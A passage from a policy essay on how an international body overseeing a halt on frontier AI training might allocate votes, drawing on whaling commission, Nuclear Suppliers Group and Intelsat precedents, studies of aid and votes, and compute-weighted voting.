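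Landemore and Tang would take the decision away from governments. They propose a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI, with members who reflect humanity's diversity and are independent of both the laboratories and the states. Organizers of such assemblies normally choose members by lot. A thousand people drawn at random from the world's population in 2005 would have included about 203 from China, 168 from India, 46 from the United States and 5 from Kenya. A population-weighted vote would give these countries the same shares, but the 203 Chinese members could disagree with one another and with their government, whereas a national delegation casts all its votes together.

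An assembly that set the pace could also rule on exceptions to it, at least on broad questions such as whether a cure for a disease justifies a given risk. It would be poorly equipped to judge whether a containment method had worked, and telling a thousand people the details might spread dangerous knowledge. Its rulings would also be harder to enforce than a council's, because it would have no governments behind it. It might work better advising the voters than replacing them.

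### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments without frontier developers have asked for more influence, but seldom for a particular voting rule. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, as wanting rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for Africa to have a stake in writing the rules. Both were talking about who makes the rules, and rules that every state helped write could still let a handful of states decide the exemptions.

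Pakistan came closest to addressing the question of exemptions. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A halt could easily become gatekeeping, because the United States and China would keep the models they had already trained, while a Pakistani laboratory that wanted to catch up would need permission, perhaps from those same two governments.

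Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that would set principles and create institutions, leaving the details for later. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he also thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money involved. He wanted all states to have a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a UN convention. Finland and Norway launched an appeal that week, supported by 22 leaders, asking governments to explore an international institution for frontier AI.

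In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where every member state can vote, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites the UN's press release for a count of 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development, but it excludes military uses. It was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

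This vote is the nearest thing to a test of how an equal vote on AI would go, and it did not split states by whether they had developers. The United States voted no along with Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay, most of which host no frontier developer. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as the draft's co-sponsors. Many of the objections were about procedure, and Russia's sponsorship cannot have helped in Europe, so the result is weak evidence of how these governments would vote on a training run. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that states without developers would vote as one bloc.

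The draft passed because UN committees need only a simple majority and ignore abstentions. It received 58% of the yes and no votes, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Its yes votes were 50 short of two thirds of the whole membership.

Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. The same difficulty would arise with exemptions, because a government that cannot pay a specialist to read a safety report would have to rely on somebody else's opinion when casting its equal vote.

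China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, among them Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia, signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for every nation to have a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Neither that report nor the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organization's voting rule. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues noted in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) that its plans were open to any sovereign state but did not yet define who would pay or who would decide.

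The voting rule would be useful to know because, if China has accepted one vote among 29 in a body it founded and hosts, at least one state with frontier developers is willing to risk being outvoted on AI. But this would be a fairly small concession unless the organization can refuse China something it wants.

Many of these governments want wider access to AI at least as much as tighter limits on it. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to her country being a mere user of technology designed elsewhere. The Russian draft also calls for broader access for developing countries (Aleshin 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Nigeria's president, in a speech his vice president delivered, refused to surrender the country's technological future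 "to paranoia". Argentina opposes any preemptive regulation of AI. India insists on every nation's right to develop its own models, and might one day want an exemption.

Equal votes would therefore not guarantee a strict halt. Kenya might approve an American training run if the developer promised African hospitals cheap use of the resulting model. Such a promise could be a reasonable condition of approval if every country benefited, but a promise made only to the governments whose votes the applicant needed would be hard to distinguish from vote-buying.

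## One vote per state in practice: whaling and nuclear trade

Treaties usually give each member one vote, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). Two international bodies that treat their members equally have ruled on exceptions that a powerful government wanted. The International Whaling Commission has done so repeatedly since the 1980s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear exports, did so in 2008. In both bodies, the powerful governments worked hard to win over states without a whaling or nuclear industry, which had the same say as states with one.

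### A whaling ban with gaps in it

The whaling commission began in the 1940s as a group of whaling states. Any country can now join for a modest fee, even a landlocked one, and each has one vote. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the yes and no votes. Membership grew quickly between 1976 and 1982, and most of the newcomers were wealthy countries with no commercial whaling (Dippel 2015, *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*). In 1982 the enlarged commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a moratorium that set every commercial catch limit to zero from 1986. A member that wants a commercial quota now needs three quarters of the votes, so a little more than a quarter can block it.

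Some whaling countries have never had to win that vote, because the commission's founding convention lets a government opt out of a new limit by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected and still sets its own quotas for minke whales. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds.

Any government may also issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. In 2002 the commission refused Japan a commercial quota of 50 minke whales. Japan also presented research plans that year to kill about 660 whales of various species. The Animal Welfare Institute's *2002* (2002), a campaign group's account of the meeting, reports that Japan said it would kill the 50 minke whales anyway and call it science. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for purposes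 of scientific research. Japan skipped one season there, then returned with a new research program.

Iceland, which had quit the commission in 1992, sought an exemption another way, by rejoining with a reservation to the moratorium. In May 2002 the members voted 25 to 20 to treat it as an observer, but in October they accepted it as a member by 19 to 18. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Membership questions needed only a simple majority, so 19 votes were enough to admit a state with a lasting exemption.

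The drafters of an AI halt could leave similar gaps by accident. If governments could certify their own training runs as safety research, few would ask for a vote on an exemption.

### The bowhead vote of 2002

The moratorium covers only commercial whaling. The commission sets separate quotas for indigenous peoples who hunt for food, and these also need three quarters of the votes. In May 2002, at a meeting in Shimonoseki, Japan, the United States and Russia asked the commission to renew the bowhead whale quota for native hunters in Alaska and in Chukotka, in Russia's far northeast. The commission normally renewed such quotas by consensus, but this time Japan called for a vote, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Commission bans bowhead whaling in Russia and Alaska*. The request received 32 votes in favor and 11 against, with 2 abstentions, which at 74.4% was one vote short of the required three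 quarters.

Concern for the whales had little to do with the defeat. The commission's scientists had agreed that the stock, which numbered more than 9,000, could sustain the hunt. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Press Release from 54th Annual Meeting* (2002), some of the eleven opponents said that the Alaskan and Chukotkan hunters should have their quota, but that Japan should also get whales for four coastal villages. They voted against the hunters' quota because the commission had refused Japan's request.

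The Japan Times' *IWC meeting ends in a bitter divide* (2002) reported that the American commissioner, Rolland Schmitten, called the vote the most unfair in the commission's history. Neal McCaleb, Assistant Secretary at the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, said it would deprive Alaska's Eskimos of 80% of their food supply. Japan's side accused the Americans of hypocrisy in a press release, Scoop's *Alaskan's Lose Quota Due To USA's Hypocrisy* (2002), in which its alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, complained that the commission had for years let Alaskans hunt an endangered whale. The complaint had some merit, since minke whales are far more numerous than bowheads. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, explained that the majority treated the two requests differently because the Japanese villages would have sold the meat.

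The United States and Russia got their quota five months later at a special meeting in Cambridge, England, before any hunters missed a season. The terms had barely changed, according to an account by the International Whaling Commission (2002). The quota was still 280 whales, but hunters could strike 67 a year instead of 68, and the scientists would review the numbers in 2004. Every member accepted this. Japan had won a second hearing for its coastal villages by linking the two requests, but it lost the vote 19 to 16.

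A government could do the same with training exemptions. China and its allies might block an American medical model until the other members approved a Chinese general-purpose run, and under a two-thirds rule they would need only a little more than a third of the votes to block it. The whaling commission removed much of this leverage in 2018, when it voted 58 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to renew indigenous quotas automatically unless the scientific advice or the hunters' needs change. An AI agreement could renew exemptions for narrow models in the same way, though this would not help anyone making a first request.

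### Japan's requests and its exit

Japan's own requests for commercial quotas never came close to three quarters:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: moratorium | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% |
| May 2002: bowhead quota for indigenous hunters | 32 | 11 | 2 | 74% |
| May 2002: 50 minke whales for Japan's coastal villages | 20 | 21 | 3 | 49% |
| 2014: 17 minke whales for the same villages | 19 | 39 | 2 | 33% |
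| 2018: Japan's package to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% |

The 2018 package would have restarted commercial quotas for abundant species. It would also have begun changing the convention so that a simple majority could set catch limits. The vote count shows why Japan wanted this change. Japan had 27 of the 68 yes and no votes, so it needed 24 opponents to change sides to reach the required three quarters. Recruiting friendly new members instead would have taken 96 of them, more than the commission's whole membership, because every recruit also raises the total. Under a simple majority, 8 converts or 15 recruits would have been enough.

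Three months after losing the vote, Japan announced that it was leaving the whaling convention, which requires only about six months' notice. Japan's membership ended on June 30, 2019, and its ships went out to hunt commercially the next day.

Japan's departure led to fewer whale deaths. Its last research programs had planned to kill 637 whales a year, about half of them in the Antarctic. After leaving, it gave up the Antarctic hunt, and its quota for 2020 was 383. Most Japanese people had stopped eating whale meat, so the industry had little use for a bigger catch. But a government that left an AI halt would probably do so to train the model the others had refused to allow, and a single training run might endanger everyone. The two drafts for a halt require twice as much notice of withdrawal and include measures to disable the departing state's chips.

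Japan's allies stayed in the commission. At its meeting in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it, according to Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. The campaign group OceanCare reports in *IWC70* that supporters withdrew the resolution in the face of massive opposition. The moratorium therefore remains in force.

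Opponents of whaling also lost a vote when their proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Greenpeace pointed out that some supporters, including Finland and Luxembourg, had not come to the meeting in Hobart, according to Astro Awani's *Cadangan wujudkan santuari paus Atlantik Selatan sekali lagi terhalang*. States without whalers have little reason to send a delegation that far. An AI body that met often to vote on technical requests would probably have the same attendance problem.

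### The exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, breaking its promise to use Canadian and American supplies only for peaceful purposes. States then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group that decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1992 the group adopted a rule against most nuclear sales to countries that kept part of their nuclear programs closed to international inspectors, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear powers. India kept its weapons plants closed, so the rule shut it out of almost all of this trade.

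In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, to reopen nuclear trade with India. India was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the United States asked the group for an exception on India's behalf. American companies hoped to win contracts.

The first attempt failed, at a meeting in Vienna on August 21 and 22, 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected, and almost half of the 45 members proposed a total of about 50 amendments, according to the peace group WILPF. The six wanted trade to stop if India tested another weapon, and they wanted a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, without such conditions.

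By the end of a second meeting, on September 4 to 6, the main holdouts were Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, none of which had a nuclear power plant. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice phoned foreign governments throughout the talks. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*). Squassoni (2008), a critic of the deal, wrote in *Missed Opportunity* of "enormous pressure" from Bush and his administration.

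China had apparently worked against the waiver behind the scenes, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy. Bush then reportedly spoke with China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day, according to Pacific Forum (2019). An absent member cannot break a consensus, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) announced on September 6 that it had adopted the waiver.

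None of these accounts describes a specific threat or payment, but the consensus rule gave Washington a reason to apply pressure. Under a two-thirds rule, the three holdouts would have lost the vote, and Rice would not have needed to make her calls. Consensus gave each of them a veto, but each had to answer to Washington for using it. A large state can withstand that pressure for much longer. Ireland held out for about two weeks, while China has led the opposition to India's membership since India applied to join the group in 2016.

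The small states did get some concessions. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated his country's promise not to test nuclear weapons, and the waiver is based on his statement. Members must report certain sales to India and agreed to consult if any member thinks circumstances require it. The text also mentions the group's existing call for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that the group tightened those rules for everyone in 2011, and that critics in India took this as a reversal of the waiver.

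But they did not get an automatic end to trade after a nuclear test. New Zealand declared that it expected a test to void the exemption, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The exemption itself contains no such provision. The group decides by consensus, which had given Ireland a veto over granting the exemption. Under the same rule, one friendly member could block any move to cut India off, as the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) pointed out.

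Something similar happened under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which also gave each member one vote. A waiver needed two thirds of the votes cast, including those of more than half of all members. In 1955 the United States won a waiver with no end date for its limits on farm imports, and it kept the waiver until 1995. The obvious remedy is an exemption that expires unless members renew it, as exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide did. For AI, the exemption would have to expire during the training run, because the model exists once the run is over. Members could, for instance, approve the run in stages and look at test results before approving each stage.

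### Buying votes with aid

Critics have long accused Japan of paying poor countries to support whaling. Economists have searched aid records for such payments, and the best-known study concerns the UN Security Council. Ten of the council's fifteen members are elected for two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this turnover to compare each developing country's aid while it was on the council with its aid at other times between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide yearly changes in aid and for regional trends.

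American aid rose by 59% on average, or about $16 million a year, when a country joined the Security Council. This estimate is fairly uncertain and is significant only at the 10% level. A comparison of years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council is more convincing. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the quietest years, but their aid rose by almost 170%, or about $45 million, in the busiest. Countries could hardly have timed their election to come just before a war. Aid also began to rise in the election year and fell back soon after the term ended, which makes it unlikely that donors were simply responding to a country's need.

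Elected members of the council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would be better targets for bribery than elected members of the Security Council. Because the draft's council has no vetoes, each would have 6.7% of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, compared with less than 0.2% on the Security Council, where five members have vetoes. A country such as Kenya might make a lot of money from bribes during its two years on the draft's council.

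The Security Council study has a major acknowledged limitation. Most of the council's resolutions pass unanimously, so the aid figures cannot show that anyone changed a vote. The whaling commission offers a better test because its members split into the same two camps year after year. Dippel used its voting records from 1991 to 2006 and counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it sided with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. He then compared changes in the country's aid from Japan with changes in its aid from the United States, Britain and France, which opposed whaling. If a country had simply become more attractive to donors, aid from both sides should have risen.

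Japanese aid to a country rose only after it joined the pro-whaling camp. Aid was about $9 per inhabitant higher after one year and about $18 higher from the second year on. For Dominica, with some 70,000 people, $18 per person comes to about $1.3 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per person, but this is weaker evidence of punishment. That aid had already been falling for three or four years before the countries switched sides, and in the full sample the effect disappears once Dippel allows for that trend. Perhaps governments that were losing Western aid looked for another donor. A few small Caribbean islands also account for much of the Japanese result, so it may not hold for larger countries. Two earlier studies had linked Japanese aid to whaling votes, but Dippel found that neither link held when he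 compared each country only with itself over time.

Even Dippel's method cannot show how a country would have voted without the money. Carter and Stone (2010) point out that donors may prefer to help governments that already agree with them. A new government in St. Lucia might support whaling out of conviction and get on better with Japan as a result, and the records would look the same as if Japan had bought its vote. The timing makes a reward likely, but Japan may have rewarded a government that needed no persuading. Antigua and its partners were still promoting whaling in 2026, seven years after Japan had left. Conservation groups think these governments represent Japan's interests, though the governments may also believe what they say about whaling.

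Whatever the reasons for these votes, they won only minor victories. In 2006 the pro-whaling camp passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. It had no legal effect because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. A high threshold makes it more expensive to buy an exemption and cheaper to buy a refusal, but under a halt a bought refusal is less dangerous than a bought exemption.

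Secret ballots might deter vote buying, since a buyer could not check how a state had voted. Japan proposed them every year from 2001 to 2006, and its opponents suspected that it wanted to hide the votes it had bought. Dippel suggests that secrecy might have helped Japan because governments whose citizens disliked whaling would have found it easier to vote for it in secret. On AI, a secret ballot would protect a government that wanted to defy Washington, but its citizens could not find out whether it had sold its vote at the expense of their safety.

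### How well the equal votes worked

Even so, the moratorium has lasted forty years. Japan spent more than thirty of those years asking for a commercial quota and never got one. Whalers have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986, according to Jennifer D. (2026), in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*, whereas they killed about 700,000 in the 1960s alone. The ban does not explain the whole decline, because many stocks had collapsed before 1982 and demand for whale products was falling. Still, under equal votes the commission did not give in whenever a rich member asked. Even the United States had to ask twice for its bowhead quota and its India waiver, and in Vienna it had to accept conditions that India did not want. A body controlled only by the nuclear powers would have had little reason to ask for those conditions.

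These refusals held partly because of economic pressure. Dippel cites the legal scholar David Caron, who concluded that without economic sanctions, Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union would have opted out of the moratorium and carried on whaling. Much of that pressure came from the United States, which could close its fishing grounds and markets to them. If the United States itself sought a training exemption, others would have to apply the pressure. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do so in principle, since American developers depend on their chips and chipmaking equipment, but all four rely on the United States for their defense.

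## Votes in proportion to computing power

The whaling moratorium held partly because the United States could close its fishing grounds to whalers. Few governments could put similar pressure on a frontier developer, and most of the governments that could do so host many AI chips or help make them. In a compute-weighted vote, a state's vote would count for more the larger its share of the world's compute capacity, meaning the AI computing hardware it hosts, owns or controls. This would give those governments more say over training exemptions and leave states such as Kenya with very little.

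### From chips to votes

If votes simply matched chips, a state with no chips would have no vote at all. Drafters could soften this by dividing part of the votes equally:

weight = *b*/*n* + (1 − *b*) × compute share

Here *b* is the part of the votes that members divide equally, and *n* is the number of members. Setting *b* to 100% gives each member one vote, and setting it to zero allocates votes only by each member's share of chips. That share has to be calculated from the members' chips, not the world's, or the weights will not add up to 100% when some states stay out.

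Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The table applies these figures to an agreement with 100 members that together hold all the world's AI chips. Its last two columns assume that an applicant may not vote on its own request.

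| Equal part (*b*) | United States | China | A state with no AI chips | US share of the vote on a Chinese request | China's share of the vote on a US request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 10% | 0% | 80% | 36% |
| 20% | 57.8% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 63% | 19% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 39% | 9% |
| 80% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 16% | 3% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If applicants could vote and a simple majority were enough, the United States could approve its own runs alone unless *b* was above 31%. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need others' votes once *b* passed about 8%. But it could still block anyone else's request by itself until *b* reached about 55%, when more than half the votes would be allocated without regard to computing power.

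Making applicants abstain affects the United States and China unequally. With *b* at zero and a two-thirds rule, China alone could block an American request, but the United States alone could either block or approve a Chinese one. With *b* at 50%, the United States alone could still block a Chinese request, while China would need substantial support from other countries to block an American one.

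The equal part also favors groups of small and medium-sized states. If it made up 50% of the votes, the EU's 27 members would together have 13.5% of all votes before any were added for their computing power, more than twice China's total.

### Whose chips they are

Epoch AI's national shares count chips by location. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, so customs records can show where they go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Counting by location is probably the most practical measure for a treaty, because inspectors can visit a building and the local government can cut off its electricity.

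Counting by owner would favor the United States even more. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies own some of the rest. A data center that Microsoft runs in the Netherlands would add to the Dutch vote under a location rule and to the American vote under an ownership rule.

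Whether the rule counts chips by location or by owner would matter a great deal to countries that host foreign data centers. The United Arab Emirates has announced projects totaling 5 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which expects the whole world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031. The Emirates would therefore host about 1.4% of the total. In a 100-member agreement with *b* at 50%, counting that share would raise the country's vote from 0.5% to about 1.2%. If American companies owned the chips and the rule counted owners, the United States would receive the whole increase.

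Counting positions in the AI supply chain by company headquarters can give a different result from counting them by where operations are located, and Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory proves government control. They found that companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine positions, while operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam occupy one position, while operations on Vietnamese territory account for four.

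A third possibility is to count the chips a state's developers use. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so an ownership rule credits the cloud company's country even when a foreign developer does the training. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, and Epoch AI leaves those rentals out of its smuggling estimates. Counting by use would therefore raise China's share, though it is hard to say by how much.

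Use is also the easiest of these measures to dispute or manipulate. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a Brazilian customer, the United States, China and Brazil could each claim the use. A government might also rent thousands of chips for the week of the count to gain votes.

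Taiwan and the Netherlands would rank low on all three measures, yet both could stop the supply of new chips. Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from a single Taiwanese chipmaker, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A rule that gave votes for control over chipmaking would move both countries near the top.

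This kind of control is hard to turn into percentages, because a stoppage at any of several steps halts production. Drafters could use spending on components, which Epoch AI puts at about $53 billion in 2025 for four major chip designers. That figure covers chip fabrication, packaging and memory, so Taiwan and South Korea would get large shares. The Netherlands would get almost nothing, because ASML's machines are factory equipment, not components.

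Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing would almost certainly object to its joining a treaty as a state. China might even count Taiwan's factories in its own total, which would move China from a distant second place to near first if votes were based on chipmaking.

### Checking the count

Even after the members had agreed to count chips by location, they would have to decide how to compare different chips. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, using the highest speed at which a chip can perform 8-bit operations. That favors the United States, because Chinese chips tend to be slower and use more electricity for the same work. China's share varies more than threefold between published counts:

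| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips (何) | 18% |
| Performance of large chip clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | 15% |
| Electric power of AI chips (Europe 2031) | 11.5% |
| Compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 10% |
| H100-equivalents (Europe 2031) | about 5% |

With *b* at 20%, China would have 14.6% of the votes on the highest of these figures and 4.2% on the lowest. Its negotiators would have good reason to argue for counting chips or gigawatts.

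The figures also come from different data, so the fall from 15% to 10% may not be a real decline. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the cluster performance in the older dataset, which Epoch AI estimates covered only 10–20% of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of that data as a lower bound because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. In the newer data, the United States is pulling further ahead, with 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026.

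Smuggling makes all these numbers less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Ownership can be just as unclear. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and has a complicated network of owners who may have ties to China.

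*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in technical methods for locating chips. An AI agreement could use the same methods, though they would not show who owns a chip or what it is doing.

If the rule counted only chips that inspectors had seen, it might encourage some governments to reveal their chips, since they would get no votes for undeclared ones. It would also make exaggeration difficult, because inspectors could ask to see the chips a government claimed to have. Governments could still hide chips, since inspectors cannot ask to see chips that a government denies having.

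But a government planning a secret training run would hardly give up its chips for votes. Judging by figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in mid-2026. A hidden stock of 660,000 would be 1.5% of that, worth less than one percentage point of the vote with *b* at 50%. If the government could connect those chips and run each at a typical 400 trillion operations a second, it would take about an hour to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which both draft halts would ban training.

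Deciding whether to count idle chips is another difficulty. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so counting these chips would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, even though they were not in use. Counting only installed chips would exclude them but would also encourage governments to plug in old machines before each count.

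Whatever measure of computing power the members chose, their counts would soon be out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, the chips included in one count would make up only 40% of the stock's computing power a year later and about 1% after five years, the usual interval between the International Monetary Fund's reviews of voting shares. The voting weights therefore seem to need revision at least once a year to stay current.

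### What the weights would encourage

Supporters of weighting votes by compute can argue that the states with the most chips lose the most when members refuse a training run. This is partly true, but those chips can still run existing models for paying customers. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top frontier laboratories. A state could therefore have a large share of it without having any developer that wanted an exemption.

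A better argument is that the states with the most computing power can enforce decisions. But a government can forbid a run on its own territory by law, without an international vote. Extra votes would help it approve its own runs and judge those of other countries. Its own chips would not help it much to enforce decisions about other countries' runs, but control over chip supplies would. This argument therefore supports giving more votes to Taiwan and the Netherlands at least as much as to the United States.

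The risk that a powerful state would leave the agreement is probably the best reason for weighting votes. Outside an agreement, the United States could stop a Chinese training run only by pressure or force. With *b* at 50% and a two-thirds rule, it could block one with its own votes, though it would still need other states' votes to approve an American one. This might keep the United States in the agreement without letting it exempt itself from the halt.

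The drawback is that more chips would earn more votes, in an agreement meant to restrain what states do with chips. One percentage point of the world's compute is about 440,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, these would cost $11 billion, excluding buildings and power supply, and with *b* at 50% they would add only half a percentage point to the owner's share of the vote. Few governments would build data centers just for that. But companies already want to build them, and a state just short of being able to block a request alone would have a strong reason to let them.

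Freezing the voting weights on the day of signing would remove this incentive, but it would also make the American lead permanent. A compromise would update each state's share but cap how far its votes could rise in a year. States might still add computing power ahead of future counts, but they would gain votes more slowly.

Export controls are a worse problem, because they would let one member change another's votes. The United States decides which American chips China may buy, and China cannot easily replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could reduce China's future voting weight by tightening its export rules, and increase a friendly country's weight by approving a large sale. China would be unlikely to accept a voting rule that gave its rival this power.

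Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a state can do with AI. The United States has about seven times as much as China, yet Finke puts the American lead in models at only about seven months. One reason may be that developers keep finding more efficient training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the compute. Chip shares may still be a fair guide to who is ahead if every developer knows the better methods, but if one developer keeps them secret, its country could be far more capable than its share of the votes reflects.

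A measure of raw speed also leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The comparison concerns running models more than training them, but it gives negotiators another reason to disagree about which chips are worth the most.

### How Intelsat's votes moved

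Forethought modeled its plan on Intelsat, an international organization in which the US share of votes did fall. In 1962 the US Congress authorized a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in a global satellite system, according to the company's own history. Intelsat began two years later with eleven countries, and Comsat took 61% of the ownership and votes.

Major decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% at the start. Comsat alone could therefore block any major decision, but it needed partners to pass one. The interim rules also kept its share from falling below about 50.6% as new members joined.

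Other governments accepted this while they had little satellite technology, but they wanted different permanent terms. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* contains the proposal that American negotiators had ready by October 1967. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* set the final terms and took effect in February 1973. Intelsat then recalculated each member's investment share every year based on how much that member used the satellites. Votes on the Board of Governors followed those shares, though some domestic use did not count toward votes.

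No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. Because of the second option, a large user could not block a decision alone, or even with two partners.

The same cap, applied to compute weights in a 100-member agreement with *b* at zero, would cut the American vote from 72% to 40%. Each of the other 99 members would gain about 0.3 percentage points, which would make up nearly all of Kenya's new vote. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could still block any request unless the drafters also copied the second route. They might prefer not to, because that route would also make dangerous runs easier to approve.

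The American share of Intelsat fell to about a quarter by around 1980 and about a fifth by the late 1990s. The United States remained a member, but in 1984 President Ronald Reagan approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, mainly to promote competition rather than to recover lost votes. A country can more easily accept a minority share in an organization it can compete with, and a halt would forbid the equivalent, which is training AI without an exemption. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and the FCC (2004), the American communications regulator, later approved its sale to investors.

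Intelsat also had good reason to give heavier users more votes, since members who sent more calls paid more toward the satellites. Under a halt, there is no such reason to reward members for acquiring chips.

Computing power is unlikely to spread among countries as satellite use did. The members at the two ends of an international call each paid for half of the satellite link. Other countries therefore accounted for half of the traffic from Americans' international calls, however many calls Americans made, and their share of the total grew as more of them joined and built ground stations. In contrast, a data center in Texas can train a model without a matching data center in Kenya.

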